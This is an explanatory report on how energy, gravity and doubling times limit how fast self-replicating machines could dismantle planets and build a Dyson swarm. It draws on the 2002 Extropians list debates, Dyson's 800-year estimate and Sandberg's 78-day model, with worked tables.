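# Whether energy and matter limit how fast a self-improving intelligence could expand through a solar system

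## The question and where it comes from

A self-improving intelligence is a machine intelligence that can design better versions of itself and of the machines it uses. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, in a passage from which *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) starts. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed every human at such work could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Many writers call the resulting burst of progress a singularity, a word that *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) did much to popularise. Most of them ask how clever such a machine could become, and how soon. A more physical question is how fast it could expand by turning the rock, metal, gas and sunlight of a solar system like ours into more machines. Published answers vary widely, with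 estimates for dismantling a single planet ranging from days to many millennia.

One of the plainest early statements of the problem comes from the Extropians mailing list in May 2002. The Extropians were technological optimists with a base in California. McClellan (1995), in *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British newspaper *The Observer*, described them as libertarians who wanted to live forever and travel through space. In a thread called "Post Singularity Earth", members discussed whether machines would leave our planet alone. Lee Corbin, a member of the list, thought they would not, and that telling them only 1% of the Earth remained would be like telling an oil tycoon about an untapped field.

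On 11 May Robert Bradbury (2002), whose manuscript *Matrioshka Brains* (1999) is about computers in nested shells around a star, answered in *Re: Post Singularity Earth* that the Earth would come late in any sensible order of work. However smart AIs become, he wrote, the laws of physics still apply to them. They need time to get material out of gravity wells, the regions around planets and moons that matter needs energy to escape, and they need energy to move it around the solar system. He concluded that humanity would get "at least a thousand years or so of gradual adaptation". He therefore doubted that there would be a hard takeoff, a singularity that takes days to months rather than decades, "at least in the physical realm".

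Corbin (2002) replied within hours. He also assumed no magic physics, and he accepted that the Earth's iron core would be of little use. But he thought that in some likely scenarios people would not have even "a thousand minutes", and he asked why a superintelligent AI should not transform the surface of the Earth within days or weeks.

The next day Eugen Leitl (2002), in a message under the same title, took a position similar to Corbin's, but not the same. Leitl granted that there are "kinetic limits to the rate of growth" but thought them loose. He argued that exponential processes speed up quickly, so machines that began with matter already scattered and easy to lift would not need many years to dim the Sun. They would consume small rocks first, and the Moon and similar bodies soon after. Leitl also allowed that some technologies might have a high threshold, such as needing the whole output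 of a star to build, and that each of these would delay growth for a while.

Neither man was firmly committed to fast or slow expansion, as they had argued the opposite sides three years earlier. In *Planetary Dismantlement*, Bradbury (1999) defended a scheme that took Mercury apart in 11 days, and Leitl objected that Bradbury had neglected the heat.

### The argument in steps

Neither Bradbury nor Leitl wrote the argument out formally. It can be put like this:

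1. Known physics applies to any intelligence, however capable.
2. To expand, an intelligence must turn raw matter into machines, and must move matter from where it lies to where it is useful.
3. Transforming and moving matter has a minimum cost in energy and in time.
4. Some of the technologies for doing this do not exist yet, and acquiring them takes time as well.

Therefore expansion has a maximum speed.

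A reader who expects a superintelligence to discover new physics will object to the opening premise. Bradbury dismissed that possibility as magic, and Leitl dismissed the idea of turning matter directly into energy with microscopic singularities as "lunatic fringe stuff". These dismissals don't prove that new physics is impossible, but it would have to be of a rather particular kind to break the argument. A better energy source, for example, would give the machines more power, but lifting a kilogram off the Earth would take as much energy as before.

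*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* gives a simple example of how energy requirements limit the speed of growth. Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make from raw materials and delivers 10 megajoules a day. Its energy payback time, the time it needs to produce the energy used to make it, is then ten days. An economy that runs on such panels cannot grow faster than that payback time allows, even if labour, design and materials are free. A more intelligent system can shorten the payback time by designing a thinner panel or a less wasteful furnace, but cannot reduce it to zero as long as making a panel takes energy.

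On 12 May, Bradbury pointed out that a cubic nanometre can hold some 10^148 different arrangements of atoms, far more than any AI could explore in a few days, so an AI would need time to find the best design for its future hardware. Leitl answered that a design need not be the best one to be very useful, and that the constraints nearly determine the design. He seems right that exhaustive search is unnecessary, since engineers build bridges without considering every possible one. But his answer doesn't establish how long it would take to find, test and debug a good-enough design.

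Both men held all four premises, and Corbin gave no sign of rejecting any of them. The premises imply only that expansion has a maximum speed, which could be a planet a week or a planet every ten thousand years. Deriving Bradbury's thousand years also requires knowing how much power the machines start with, how fast that power grows, how much matter they must move and how far. Neither Bradbury's message nor Leitl's contains such a calculation, so their figures are best read as the hunches of well-informed people.

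### Thinking, building and spreading

Part of the disagreement comes from using the word "fast" for three different things: thinking, industrial growth and travel.

The speed of thought is how quickly a machine reasons and improves its own design. The list had debated this in September 1998 (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). In that exchange, Vinge distinguished hard from soft takeoffs and ranked a very hard one as most likely. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected the singularity between one hour and one year after the first AI with more than human scientific ability. Forecasts like these rest mainly on how fast computers run. A mind that worked a million times faster than a human one would live through a subjective year in about 32 seconds.

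Industrial growth is how quickly a stock of factories, robots and power plants multiplies. Faster thinking may contribute to this growth without determining its rate. The economist Robin Hanson raised this objection in 1998. He argued that processors had become enormously faster over the previous century while economic growth had barely responded, and that people had always had more ideas than they could put into practice. Hal Finney replied that computers might so far have supplied too little of the world's thinking for the effect to show. His reply is still reasonable, and it becomes easier to test as machines do more of the thinking.

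Davidson and colleagues separate the two speeds more carefully by distinguishing improvements in AI software, improvements in chip technology, and the production of more chips, each with its own delay. They wrote in 2025 that training a new leading model took about three months, filling the world with a new generation of chips took many months, and building a new chip factory took years. They therefore thought a takeoff lasting minutes, hours or days very unlikely. They also expected the delays to shrink as AI advances. They cited fruit flies as evidence of how far, since a population with ample food can double in about a day, and each new fly includes a brain. But they acknowledged that factories might never match that rate, because a general-purpose computer chip may be harder to make than a fly's brain.

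Speed can also mean how soon machines can reach a new body in space and put it to work. Light travels from the Sun to Neptune in a little over four hours, while the spacecraft Voyager 2 took twelve years to get there from Earth. A faster ship would shorten the trip, but a design transmitted in hours still needs hardware at the destination to build it.

Separating these speeds resolves some of the 2002 dispute. Corbin's figure of days or weeks is for the Earth's surface, where nothing has to leave a gravity well, while Bradbury's figure of a thousand years is for the solar system, so both could be right. Leitl made claims about both. Besides his claim about the dimming of the Sun, he held that fuel on the Earth's surface and in the top few metres of soil would be enough to transform that surface in a few days. Bradbury commented "if unopposed", which is a point about human resistance rather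 than physics.

The remaining dispute is whether a fast-thinking machine would expand into space at all. Corbin thought getting into space was much harder than spreading over the ground. On 13 May, Corbin added that light travels about a foot in a nanosecond, so to a sufficiently fast mind even a few kilometres would be a long way, and raw materials on other planets would seem hopelessly distant. Leitl objected that this assumed a single individual. Machines in a population would have neighbours a centimetre away, and the population would spread by reproducing, as living things do. If Leitl is right, the slow members of the population matter little, because those that travel would fill the solar system.

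Computing and expanding also compete for the same energy. Bradbury (2001), in *Astroengineering*, put this to Hanson as a puzzle in economics. A civilisation that has begun to collect sunlight on a large scale can use that energy to compute now, or to take more planets apart so that it can compute more later. If it uses all the energy for computing, it never dismantles Jupiter. A machine civilisation might therefore have reasons to expand more slowly than the maximum possible speed. Bradbury suggested one reason to go faster in the 2002 thread, where he wrote that the severity of a singularity depends on how much matter and energy one can capture in the shortest time.

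### Energy, power and doubling times

Energy, measured in joules, is the capacity to do work. Lifting a small apple by one metre takes about one joule. Power is the rate at which energy flows, and one watt is one joule per second. An electric kettle draws about 2,000 watts. Dismantling a planet takes a certain amount of energy, and the Sun supplies power, so dividing the energy by the power gives an estimate of how long the dismantling would take.

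The physicist Freeman Dyson did this division in 1960. Dyson, in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, wanted to show astronomers that a civilisation might surround its star with a habitat and so give itself away by its heat. The supply of matter and the supply of energy, he wrote, ultimately limit the expansion of any technically advanced species. For our solar system he took the mass of Jupiter as the matter within reach and the Sun's whole output, about 4 × 10^26 watts, as the power. Taking Jupiter apart and rearranging it would need about 10^37 joules, hence:

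10^37 joules ÷ (4 × 10^26 watts) ≈ 2.5 × 10^10 seconds ≈ 800 years.

Bradbury cited this result on the list in 2001. It may well be the basis for the 2002 figure of a thousand years, which is about the same size.

Dyson's estimate of 800 years applies only if the machines have the Sun's whole output from the first day. Humanity now uses roughly 2 × 10^13 watts, about one part in twenty trillion of that output. At this power the same job would take more than a million times the present age of the universe. The time needed therefore depends on how fast the power supply grows.

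A stock of machines that builds more machines of the same kind grows exponentially, doubling in a fixed time however large it has become. Ten doublings multiply it by about a thousand, and forty by about a trillion. Dyson applied the same arithmetic to an economy growing at 1% a year, which doubles every 70 years. He reckoned that it would grow a trillionfold in some 3,000 years, a period he called quite short.

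From humanity's present power to the full output of the Sun is about 44 doublings. The time this takes depends entirely on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Time for 44 doublings | What the doubling time corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| 70 years | about 3,100 years | Dyson's growth of 1% a year |
| 23 years | about 1,000 years | growth of 3% a year, close to the recent pace of the world economy |
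| 1 year | 44 years | a fully automated economy, on one estimate |
| 12 weeks | about 10 years | one reading of Leitl's "not many years" |
| 1 day | about 6 weeks | fruit flies with unlimited food |

AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* derives the one-year estimate from the US government's accounts of what each industry buys from every other.

The arithmetic is crude because it assumes a constant doubling time throughout the expansion, but it turns two vague phrases into a specific disagreement. Bradbury's thousand years would fit an industry that grew no faster than human industry does now. Leitl's view requires machines that copy themselves and their power supply several times a year. Anyone defending the thousand-year estimate therefore has to explain what would slow self-copying machines to the pace of a human economy, and citing "the laws of physics" does not yet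 explain it. Defending the ten-year estimate means showing that a doubling time of weeks can be sustained despite heat, distance and scarce materials.

Because the growth is exponential, the machines would still be catching less than a thousandth of the Sun's light after 34 of the 44 doublings. Nearly all of the visible change would come in the last few doublings, so even a thousand-year expansion would not be gradual at its end. Leitl described something like this when he wrote that initial growth might be slow and the rest "lightning quick".

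The other feature is that the Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the sunlight. About 13 doublings from today would use up all the sunlight that falls on it, and the remaining 31 would have to happen elsewhere. Davidson and colleagues estimate that capturing all of the Sun's energy from space would support about a billion times more computing than energy captured on Earth could. This gives a reason for Leitl's claim, which Corbin found inexplicable, that an expanding population of machines must go into space because a planet's surface restricts its growth. Corbin was surely right about the first minutes, which were the period he had in mind.

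### Gravity wells and sunlight

The heavier and more compact a planet is, the more energy it takes to leave. For a body of mass M and radius R, carrying one kilogram from the surface to a great distance takes GM/R of energy, where G is the constant of gravitation. For the Earth this is about 63 million joules, as much as a kettle uses in nearly nine hours. For the Moon it is about 2.8 million, some 22 times less. For a loose rock one kilometre across it is a fraction of a joule, so an astronaut could leave by jumping. Real launchers need more than these minimums because no engine is perfect. Moving material between orbits around the Sun also takes energy, because the Sun has its own gravity.

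In *Extreme camping*, posted in a neighbouring thread on the list, Leitl (2002) therefore advised moving into space at the first opportunity and taking resources in shallow gravity wells. Bradbury ranked the sources differently. He put Titan and Triton, the largest moons of Saturn and Neptune, near the top because he expected the machines to want carbon, and he put iron-rich planetary cores last.

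The table gives standard astronomical values for the bodies that come up most often. The sunlight column shows the power that falls on one square metre facing the Sun, above any atmosphere. This power decreases with the square of the distance from the Sun. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as Earth, so a square metre there receives one twenty-seventh as much.

| Body | Mass (kg) | Distance from the Sun (million km) | Sunlight (watts per square metre) |
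|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 3.3 × 10^23 | 58 | 9,100 |
| Venus | 4.9 × 10^24 | 108 | 2,600 |
| Earth | 6.0 × 10^24 | 150 | 1,360 |
| Moon | 7.3 × 10^22 | 150 | 1,360 |
| Mars | 6.4 × 10^23 | 228 | 590 |
| Asteroid belt (all bodies together) | about 2.4 × 10^21 | about 400 | about 190 |
| Jupiter | 1.9 × 10^27 | 778 | 50 |
| Saturn | 5.7 × 10^26 | 1,430 | 15 |
| Titan | 1.3 × 10^23 | 1,430 | 15 |
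| Uranus | 8.7 × 10^25 | 2,870 | 3.7 |
| Neptune | 1.0 × 10^26 | 4,500 | 1.5 |
| Triton | 2.1 × 10^22 | 4,500 | 1.5 |

Jupiter and Saturn hold more than nine tenths of the planets' total mass, but they get weak sunlight and have the deepest gravity wells of the planets. The asteroids are the easiest bodies to take apart, but the whole belt has only about 3% of the Moon's mass. Mercury has strong sunlight and a fairly shallow gravity well, which helps explain why Bradbury picked it in 1999.

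The differences in sunlight directly affect the doubling time. A solar collector that took ten days at Mercury to collect as much energy as was used to build it would take about 165 years at Triton. Beaming power from nearer the Sun or burning hydrogen from the giant planets in fusion reactors could avoid this delay.

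## How much energy it takes to dismantle a moon or planet

Machines taking a planet apart need energy to lift its matter out of its gravity and to turn the rock, ice or gas into useful materials, which means breaking chemical bonds and making new ones. Ordinary physics gives a fair estimate of both amounts, and so of the shortest time machines running on sunlight would need.

### Lifting the matter

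The 63 megajoules (million joules) needed to lift a kilogram from the Earth's surface is more than the average over the whole planet. The Earth would get lighter and smaller as the work went on, so each kilogram would be easier to remove than the one before. Suppose machines peel a ball of uniform density layer by layer. Once its radius has halved, only an eighth of the mass remains, and a kilogram at the new surface takes a quarter of the original energy to lift away. The cost per kilogram falls with the square of the remaining radius, and its average over all the mass is three fifths of the starting value, GM/R. For a body of mass M and radius R, the total is therefore:

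gravitational binding energy = 3GM² ÷ 5R

For the Earth this comes to 37.5 megajoules per kilogram, or 2.2 × 10^32 joules in total. Scientific American's *How Much Energy Would It Take to Blow Earth to Smithereens?* gives about 2 × 10^32, which the Sun produces in about six days. Real planets are denser towards the centre, which raises the figure by about a tenth for the Earth and, on a simple standard model of the interior, by about a quarter for Jupiter.

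The blogger thequantummilkman notes in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* that, for bodies of the same density, binding energy grows with the fifth power of the radius. Mass grows only with the cube, so a planet twice as wide takes four times as much energy per kilogram to dismantle. According to the same post, removing a fraction α of a planet's mass, from the outside inwards, takes a fraction 1 − (1 − α)^(5/3) of its binding energy. Removing the outermost 1% of Mercury's mass would therefore take about 1.7% of the energy needed for the whole planet, because the outer layers have to escape the pull of nearly all the rest.

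Binding energy accounts only for the planet's own gravity. Matter that escapes Mercury is still deep in the Sun's gravity, which Do the Math's *Stranded Resources* compares to a long hill on which the Earth makes a small dip. Moving Mercury's matter out to the Earth's orbit would take roughly another 700 megajoules per kilogram, about 130 times the energy needed to leave Mercury. Collectors that stay near Mercury's orbit avoid most of this energy requirement, and sails pushed by sunlight could supply some of the rest. Bradbury wanted the collectors outside Mercury's orbit, to limit damage from heat and radiation, but admitted that getting them there would be "an orbital nightmare", though not impossible.

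### Turning rock into materials

The energy needed for processing depends on which materials the machines need. The futurist Anders Sandberg, in one of the blog posts collected under *What kinds of grand futures are there?*, allows 2.65 megajoules per kilogram, enough to heat and melt silicon. But most of the silicon and much of the metal in rock are bound to oxygen. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Comparisons* (2016) estimates that melting rock and driving off the oxygen takes about 30 megajoules per kilogram of oxygen. If the oxygen removed is 30% of the rock's weight, this comes to about 9 megajoules per kilogram of rock.

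Bradbury's calculations assumed that the machines break every atomic bond in the planet, which he called very conservative. According to standard chemical data, this takes about 31 megajoules per kilogram for quartz and about 7 for iron. He also described a method that would take less energy, in which the machines would heat the planet until it flowed, separate the elements in a centrifuge and launch only the ones they wanted.

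Lifting away a kilogram of the Moon takes 1.7 megajoules on average, which is less than any of these processing steps takes, except perhaps moving loose rubble. Mercury takes 5.4 megajoules per kilogram, more than melting silicon but less than stripping out oxygen, so either lifting or processing could take more energy. Earth takes 37.5 megajoules per kilogram, more than even breaking all the material's chemical bonds. Jupiter takes about 1,100, so processing would add little to the total.

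For rock as dense as the Moon's, lifting and processing take equal energy on a body with a radius of about 2,200 kilometres if the machines only melt the rock, and about 4,000 kilometres if they also remove the oxygen. The Moon's radius is 1,740 kilometres and Mercury's is 2,440. On anything smaller than these two, a better furnace would therefore save more energy than a better launcher. Present-day industry also uses far more energy than the chemical minimum. Factories use well over 100 megajoules to purify a kilogram of silicon for solar panels, and at that rate processing would take more energy than lifting on the Earth as well.

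### The minimum times

The values in the table were calculated for this report by applying the binding-energy formula to standard masses and radii, not taken from published sources. The times assume that the machines use the Sun's whole output, 3.8 × 10^26 watts, without losses. The last column adds 9 megajoules per kilogram for processing, which is more than Jupiter and Saturn would require, since they are mostly hydrogen and helium and need little smelting.

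| Body | Lifting energy per kg (megajoules) | Binding energy (joules) | Time for the Sun to supply it | Time with processing added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 1.7 | 1.2 × 10^29 | 5 minutes | 34 minutes |
| Mercury | 5.4 | 1.8 × 10^30 | 80 minutes | 3.5 hours |
| Earth | 37.5 | 2.2 × 10^32 | 7 days | 8.5 days |
| Saturn | 390 | 2.2 × 10^35 | 18 years | 19 years |
| Jupiter | 1,090 | 2.1 × 10^36 | 170 years | 173 years |

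Others who have used the formula get much the same energies. thequantummilkman calculates 1.80 × 10^30 joules for Mercury. *That's No Moon*, a paper on the Death Star quoted by Gizmodo, estimates 2.25 × 10^32 joules for a planet like the Earth and 2 × 10^36 joules for Jupiter.

### Why the published times are longer

Dyson's estimate of 800 years for Jupiter is nearly five times the 170 years in the table, entirely because he assumed that more energy was needed. He allowed 10^37 joules for taking Jupiter apart and rearranging it, but gave no calculation for that figure. Carrigan (2008), in *IRAS-based Whole-Sky Upper Limit on Dyson Spheres*, a search for stars hidden by such structures, notes that it is of the order of Jupiter's gravitational self-energy, or binding energy.

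Jupiter's dense interior raises its binding energy to about 2.6 × 10^36 joules, which closes a little of the gap between the two estimates. Rearranging the matter adds little more. Dyson wanted a shell at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, and moving Jupiter's matter there from its present orbit changes its orbital energy by only about an eighth of the lifting energy. Spreading the matter into orbits tilted at every angle would take more energy, but probably still less than lifting it. The most likely explanation for the rest of the gap is that Dyson rounded up or allowed for waste. The two estimates would agree if machines turned about a quarter of the energy into lifting.

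In a July post to *SPACE*, a thread about space stations, Bradbury (1999) wrote that machines could dismantle Mercury and capture the Sun's whole output in about 11 days. With that power, they could take apart everything except Saturn and Jupiter in about 12 years. Saturn would take about 60 years and Jupiter about 600 if all the power were used on them.

Bradbury's times for Saturn and Jupiter are about three and a half times the minimum. Sandberg's post credits him with 22 days for the Earth, a little over three times the minimum. The similar ratios suggest that Bradbury started from ordinary binding energies and assumed that about 30% of the sunlight ends up as useful work. *Planetary Resource Extraction and Disassembly*, an entry in the Orion's Arm encyclopedia of a fictional universe, carries little authority, but it refers readers to an essay by Bradbury. It gives 22 days for the Earth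 and 563 years for Jupiter, and both figures imply an efficiency close to 30%.

That efficiency is reasonable for a process with four steps. Collectors turn sunlight into a beam, the beam travels to the planet, receivers turn it into electricity, and launchers turn the electricity into motion. Bradbury expected the receivers to be 70% to 90% efficient. If each step were 75% efficient, 32% of the original energy would end up as motion.

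The 12-year figure fits less well. Nearly all of it is for Uranus and Neptune, whose binding energy equals about 2.4 years of the Sun's output. Supplying that energy at 30% efficiency would take 8 years. Breaking every bond in their ice and hydrogen could account for the rest, but the same assumption would raise Saturn's time to nearly 90 years, whereas Bradbury gave 60. These are round numbers from an email and may not all come from one calculation.

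Bradbury's machines would take 11 days to dismantle Mercury, and nearly all of that time would be spent multiplying their solar collectors. At 30% efficiency, the Sun's whole output could dismantle the planet in about four hours. The machines could not capture all of that output at the start because they would be building the collectors out of Mercury as they went, using one kilogram of material per square metre.

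### Using Jupiter as fuel

The long dismantling times for the giant planets are calculated with sunlight as the only source of power. But Jupiter is mostly hydrogen, which releases energy when it fuses into helium. Bradbury (2002), in *CONF:Jupiter after Galileo and Cassini, Future Exploration of Solar Sys*, described feeding most of Jupiter into fusion reactors and keeping the heavier material at its core, about ten Earth masses, for building.

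Fusing hydrogen into helium turns about 0.7% of its mass into energy, or roughly 6 × 10^14 joules per kilogram. One kilogram of hydrogen could therefore supply enough energy to lift nearly 600,000 kilograms of Jupiter, and the hydrogen needed to dismantle the whole planet would weigh less than a twentieth of the Moon. Fusing all of Jupiter's hydrogen would yield about as much energy as the Sun gives off in 70 million years, which helps explain why Bradbury thought of the planet mainly as a fuel store.

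Ordinary hydrogen is so hard to fuse that it fuses slowly even at the temperature and pressure of the Sun's core. Deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, is much easier to fuse. Jupiter has only about two deuterium atoms for every 100,000 of hydrogen, but the planet is so large that fusing all its deuterium would release roughly ten times its binding energy. The machines would have to sift an immense amount of gas to collect the deuterium, but they would be handling that gas anyway to dismantle the planet.

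With enough fusion reactors, the machines could dismantle Jupiter in less than 170 years. Finishing in ten years would take about 17 times the Sun's power output, even if no energy were wasted, and all of that power would have to be produced or delivered around one planet. Getting rid of the heat might then be harder than finding the fuel.

### How much the minimum rules out

Sandberg describes the time a star needs to supply a planet's binding energy as a "strict lower bound" on how long dismantling the planet takes. This is correct for machines that run on sunlight, however efficient their launchers are. Bradbury (1999), in another message to *SPACE*, hoped to recapture some of the energy spent on lifting material and use it to shape the material or change its orbit. Machines could recover the energy from any speed beyond what escape requires, but the binding energy has to stay in the scattered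 matter, or the matter would fall back.

Like Dyson's estimate, the bound assumes a full set of collectors around the Sun. Carrigan called the shortage of power before then a bootstrap problem. He concluded that construction would probably take much longer than a thousand years, and noted that cathedrals and fortifications had taken between a hundred and a thousand. The bootstrap problem is real, but cathedrals are a poor guide to it because finished collectors, unlike finished parts of a cathedral, can supply power to build the rest.

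The Sun's total energy output sets only a short minimum time for dismantling rocky bodies, and would not explain the work taking centuries. Sandberg's *Dyson Sphere FAQ* estimates that self-replicating machines could turn the asteroid belt and minor moons into habitats in a few years, though the Sun gives off enough energy to process the whole belt in about a minute. In *SPACE*, written for a discussion thread, Bradbury (2000) thought machines could in theory reorganise some combination of Mercury, Venus, the asteroids and perhaps the Moon and Mars in about a year. The Sun emits the combined binding energy of these bodies in about five days, so supplying it at 30% efficiency would take a little over two weeks.

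Replying to the 11-day figure, Leitl (1999), in *SPACE*, asked for "an easy way of translating power into such a coordinated activity as planet dismantlement". Sunlight can't dig, sort or launch material without machines, and binding energy does not indicate how many machines the work would take or how quickly they could move.

Even with perfect collectors surrounding the Sun, a civilisation would need nearly two centuries to dismantle both Jupiter and Saturn by sunlight, or more than six centuries at Bradbury's efficiency. By his figures, dismantling all the planets one after another would take about 670 years. This is close enough to the 2002 figure of a "thousand years or so" that he may have had his own calculations in mind as well as Dyson's. If so, most of the thousand years is the time needed for Jupiter.

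Jupiter is a poor source of building material. Sandberg estimates in his FAQ that only about 3% of its mass is heavier than helium, and much of that lies in the core. If machines had to remove the whole planet to get it, each useful kilogram would take about 36,000 megajoules, nearly a thousand times as much as a kilogram of the Earth. Bradbury had taken a similar view in April 2000, writing that "Dyson picked the wrong planet" and calling the dismantling of Jupiter an afterthought. An expansion that began with small rocky bodies could capture most of the Sun's light long before the energy needed to dismantle Jupiter limited it.

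## How fast solar collectors could multiply if only energy limited them

Machines could use the Sun's whole output only after surrounding it with collectors, so they would start with a few and use their power to build more. Sandberg credits Bradbury with this feedback loop in the blog post *Likely not even a microDyson*. A Dyson swarm is a very large number of separate collectors that orbit a star and together catch most of its light. The astronomer Phil Plait had doubted that anyone could build one in as little as a century, but Sandberg worked out the speed of the feedback loop in a later post, collected under *What kinds of grand futures are there?*, and calculated that it would take 78 days.

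### Sandberg's model

Let A be the total area of the collectors in square metres, and k the useful power that each square metre delivers. Together they deliver kA watts. Let x be the energy needed to lift and process the material for one more square metre. If all the power goes into new collectors, the area grows at this rate:

dA/dt = (k ÷ x) × A

The more collectors there are, the faster new ones appear, so the growth is exponential. The area becomes about 2.72 times as large in every x/k seconds, a period known as the e-folding time, and it doubles in 0.69 of that period. The time needed to grow from a starting area to a final one is:

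time = (x ÷ k) × ln(A_final ÷ A_start)

The natural logarithm, ln, is the number of e-foldings between the two areas.

Sandberg assumed that the material would be mined from the Earth and that each square metre of collector would weigh one kilogram. Lifting that kilogram takes 37.5 megajoules and melting the silicon takes 2.65, so x, the energy needed per square metre, is 40.15 megajoules. He set k, the usable power per square metre, at about 300 watts, or 22% of the sunlight at the Earth's distance from the Sun. Bradbury's figures imply an efficiency of about 30%, so Sandberg's choice leaves some room for losses between the collector and the mine. Dividing x by k gives an e-folding time of about 37 hours and a doubling time of about 26 hours.

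A sphere at the Earth's distance from the Sun has an area of 2.8 × 10^23 square metres. Sandberg started with a few hundred square metres. Growing from there to the full sphere takes about 50 e-foldings, or about 78 days at 37 hours each.

The figure is somewhat low even on his own assumptions. The full swarm would weigh less than 5% of the Earth, so the machines would need only the planet's outer layers, which take the most energy per kilogram to lift. Lifting the outermost 5% takes about 61 megajoules per kilogram, not 37.5. With that correction, the swarm takes about four months to build.

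The ratio x/k is also the collectors' energy payback time, so the swarm can grow by at most a factor of e in each payback time. In 37 hours, a complete swarm could collect as much energy as its construction required. The other 76 days or so are needed because construction starts with almost no collectors.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) says that people who expect Dyson swarms soon after advanced AI rarely work out what building one would involve. The only public exception it names is Damon Binder's work on energy production. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* shows that every industry has its own payback time, because making steel takes steel and making machine tools takes machine tools. Each of these times sets an upper limit on how fast the whole economy can grow.

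### Changing the inputs

The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the 50 e-foldings.

| Assumption | Energy per square metre (megajoules) | E-folding time | Time for a full swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg's main case | 40 | 37 hours | 78 days |
| Asteroid material, with no lifting | 2.65 | 2.5 hours | 5 days |
| Breaking every chemical bond in the rock | 69 | 63 hours | 4 months |
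| Ten times the energy per square metre | 400 | 15 days | 2 years |
| Collectors of 0.78 grams per square metre | 0.03 | 104 seconds | 87 minutes |

Building collectors from asteroids would avoid nearly all the energy needed to lift material off a planet, but at one kilogram per square metre, the whole asteroid belt would provide enough material for less than 1% of the swarm. Collectors that stayed in the belt would also get only about a seventh of the sunlight they would get near the Earth, which would cancel much of the energy saving.

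Sandberg estimates that vaporising the rock instead of melting it would raise x by less than a factor of ten. The increase is probably much smaller, since even breaking every bond in quartz takes less energy than lifting it off the Earth. The tenfold case in the table therefore better represents inefficient machinery.

Thinner collectors make by far the largest difference. The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler pointed out to Sandberg that one kilogram per square metre is an arbitrary figure. Sunlight pushes a collector outwards while the Sun's gravity pulls it inwards. Because both forces weaken with the square of the distance, they balance at any distance from the Sun if the collector weighs about 0.78 grams per square metre. Such a collector could hang in place without orbiting, and it would need 1/1,282 as much material as Sandberg's standard collector.

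Contrary to what Sandberg thought, collectors this thin would not run into the minimum time set by the Sun's output, because the machines would no longer need to dismantle a planet. The whole swarm would weigh about a 27,000th as much as the Earth, and in under half a minute the Sun gives off enough energy to lift and process that much material. But 87 minutes is still not a believable construction time, so limits other than energy would matter more. Light takes more than eight minutes to get from the Sun to the Earth, and in that time the swarm would have to grow more than a hundredfold.

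The remaining input is the power per square metre. At Mercury's distance, sunlight is nearly seven times as strong as at Earth's and the sphere has a seventh of the area, so the time falls from 78 days to about 11. Bradbury's figure for dismantling Mercury is also about 11 days, though he used different inputs. Building machinery would lengthen the time. If half the mined material had to become diggers and launchers, each square metre of collector would take twice as much energy to make. Sandberg's post says the energy needed would fall in this case, which appears to be a mistake.

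None of these changes brings the result close to Bradbury's later estimate of a thousand years. The formula gives that figure only if making each square metre of collector takes about 190,000 megajoules, nearly 5,000 times Sandberg's figure. If expansion takes centuries, something other than a shortage of sunlight must be slowing it.

### A small start and a sudden finish

The starting area has little effect on the total time because it appears only inside the logarithm. Starting with ten times the area would save three and a half days. To start with as much power as humanity now uses, about 2 × 10^13 watts, the machines would need some 67,000 square kilometres of collectors, nearly the area of the Republic of Ireland. Even that would only shorten the job from 78 days to 45.

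For most of the 78 days, there would be little to see from a distance. The swarm would cover 1% of the sky around the Sun about a week before the end, and half of it with 26 hours left. At the end, it would be growing by 2 × 10^18 square metres a second, and rock with the mass of all the Earth's oceans would be leaving the planet every eleven minutes.

A factory with constant output would never finish in practice. Sandberg calculated that a present-day plant making about two million square metres of solar cells a year would need 140 million billion years. A million such plants would still need 140 billion years, ten times the age of the universe. To finish in a century at a steady pace, the builders would have to make enough collectors every second to cover nearly the area of the Atlantic Ocean.

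Sandberg suspected that Plait had a factory like that in mind. He conceded that a rate of an Atlantic a second feels absurd, but did not think that ruled it out. Exponential growth naturally exceeds that rate if the factories and launchers multiply along with the collectors.

### Forty-four doublings

Sandberg's machines start with only a plot of collectors smaller than a football pitch. Most other estimates start from the power humanity already has, which would have to double 44 times (30.6 e-foldings) to match the Sun's output.

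Dyson's estimate of 3,000 years at 1% growth a year was a loose version of this count. He put humanity's power use in 1960 at 10^13 watts, which he called generous, and the Sun's output at 4 × 10^26 watts. The ratio is 40 trillion, but his 3,000 years were for growth by a factor of one trillion. Growth by the full 40 trillion would take about 3,150 years, since the extra factor of 40 is only about five more doublings.

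*Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) estimates that a colony already established in space would need 15 to 18 doublings to reach 5 to 10 million billion watts, and another 30 to 33 to reach a Dyson sphere. These figures imply that the colony starts with about 20 to 300 billion watts, the output of a few dozen to a few hundred large power stations. Growing from there to the Sun's full output would take 50 to 54 doublings, so the paper's total of 45 to 51 is slightly low but roughly right.

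Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, apply the same arithmetic to energy demand driven up by AI. They use t = k/r, where r is the yearly growth rate and k is here the number of e-foldings between present demand and some physical limit. Present demand is 633 exajoules a year (an exajoule is 10^18 joules), and k is 30.6 if the limit is the Sun's whole output. Demand growing at 1% a year would reach that limit in about 3,000 years. At 15% a year, the rate at which they say AI's demand for power has grown over the past five years, it would take about 200 years.

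The table shows when each growth rate would reach three levels of power, starting from today's.

| Growth | Doubling time | Power equal to all sunlight reaching the Earth | 1% of the Sun's output | The Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year (Dyson) | 70 years | 910 years | 2,600 years | 3,100 years |
| 2.1% a year (world energy use, 1964 to 2024) | 32 years | 420 years | 1,200 years | 1,400 years |
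| 15% a year (Nachtrieb and Smith) | 4.6 years | 60 years | 170 years | 200 years |
| Doubling every year | 1 year | 13 years | 37 years | 44 years |
| Doubling every month | 1 month | 13 months | 3 years | 3.7 years |
| Sandberg's model | 26 hours | 2 weeks | 6 weeks | 7 weeks |

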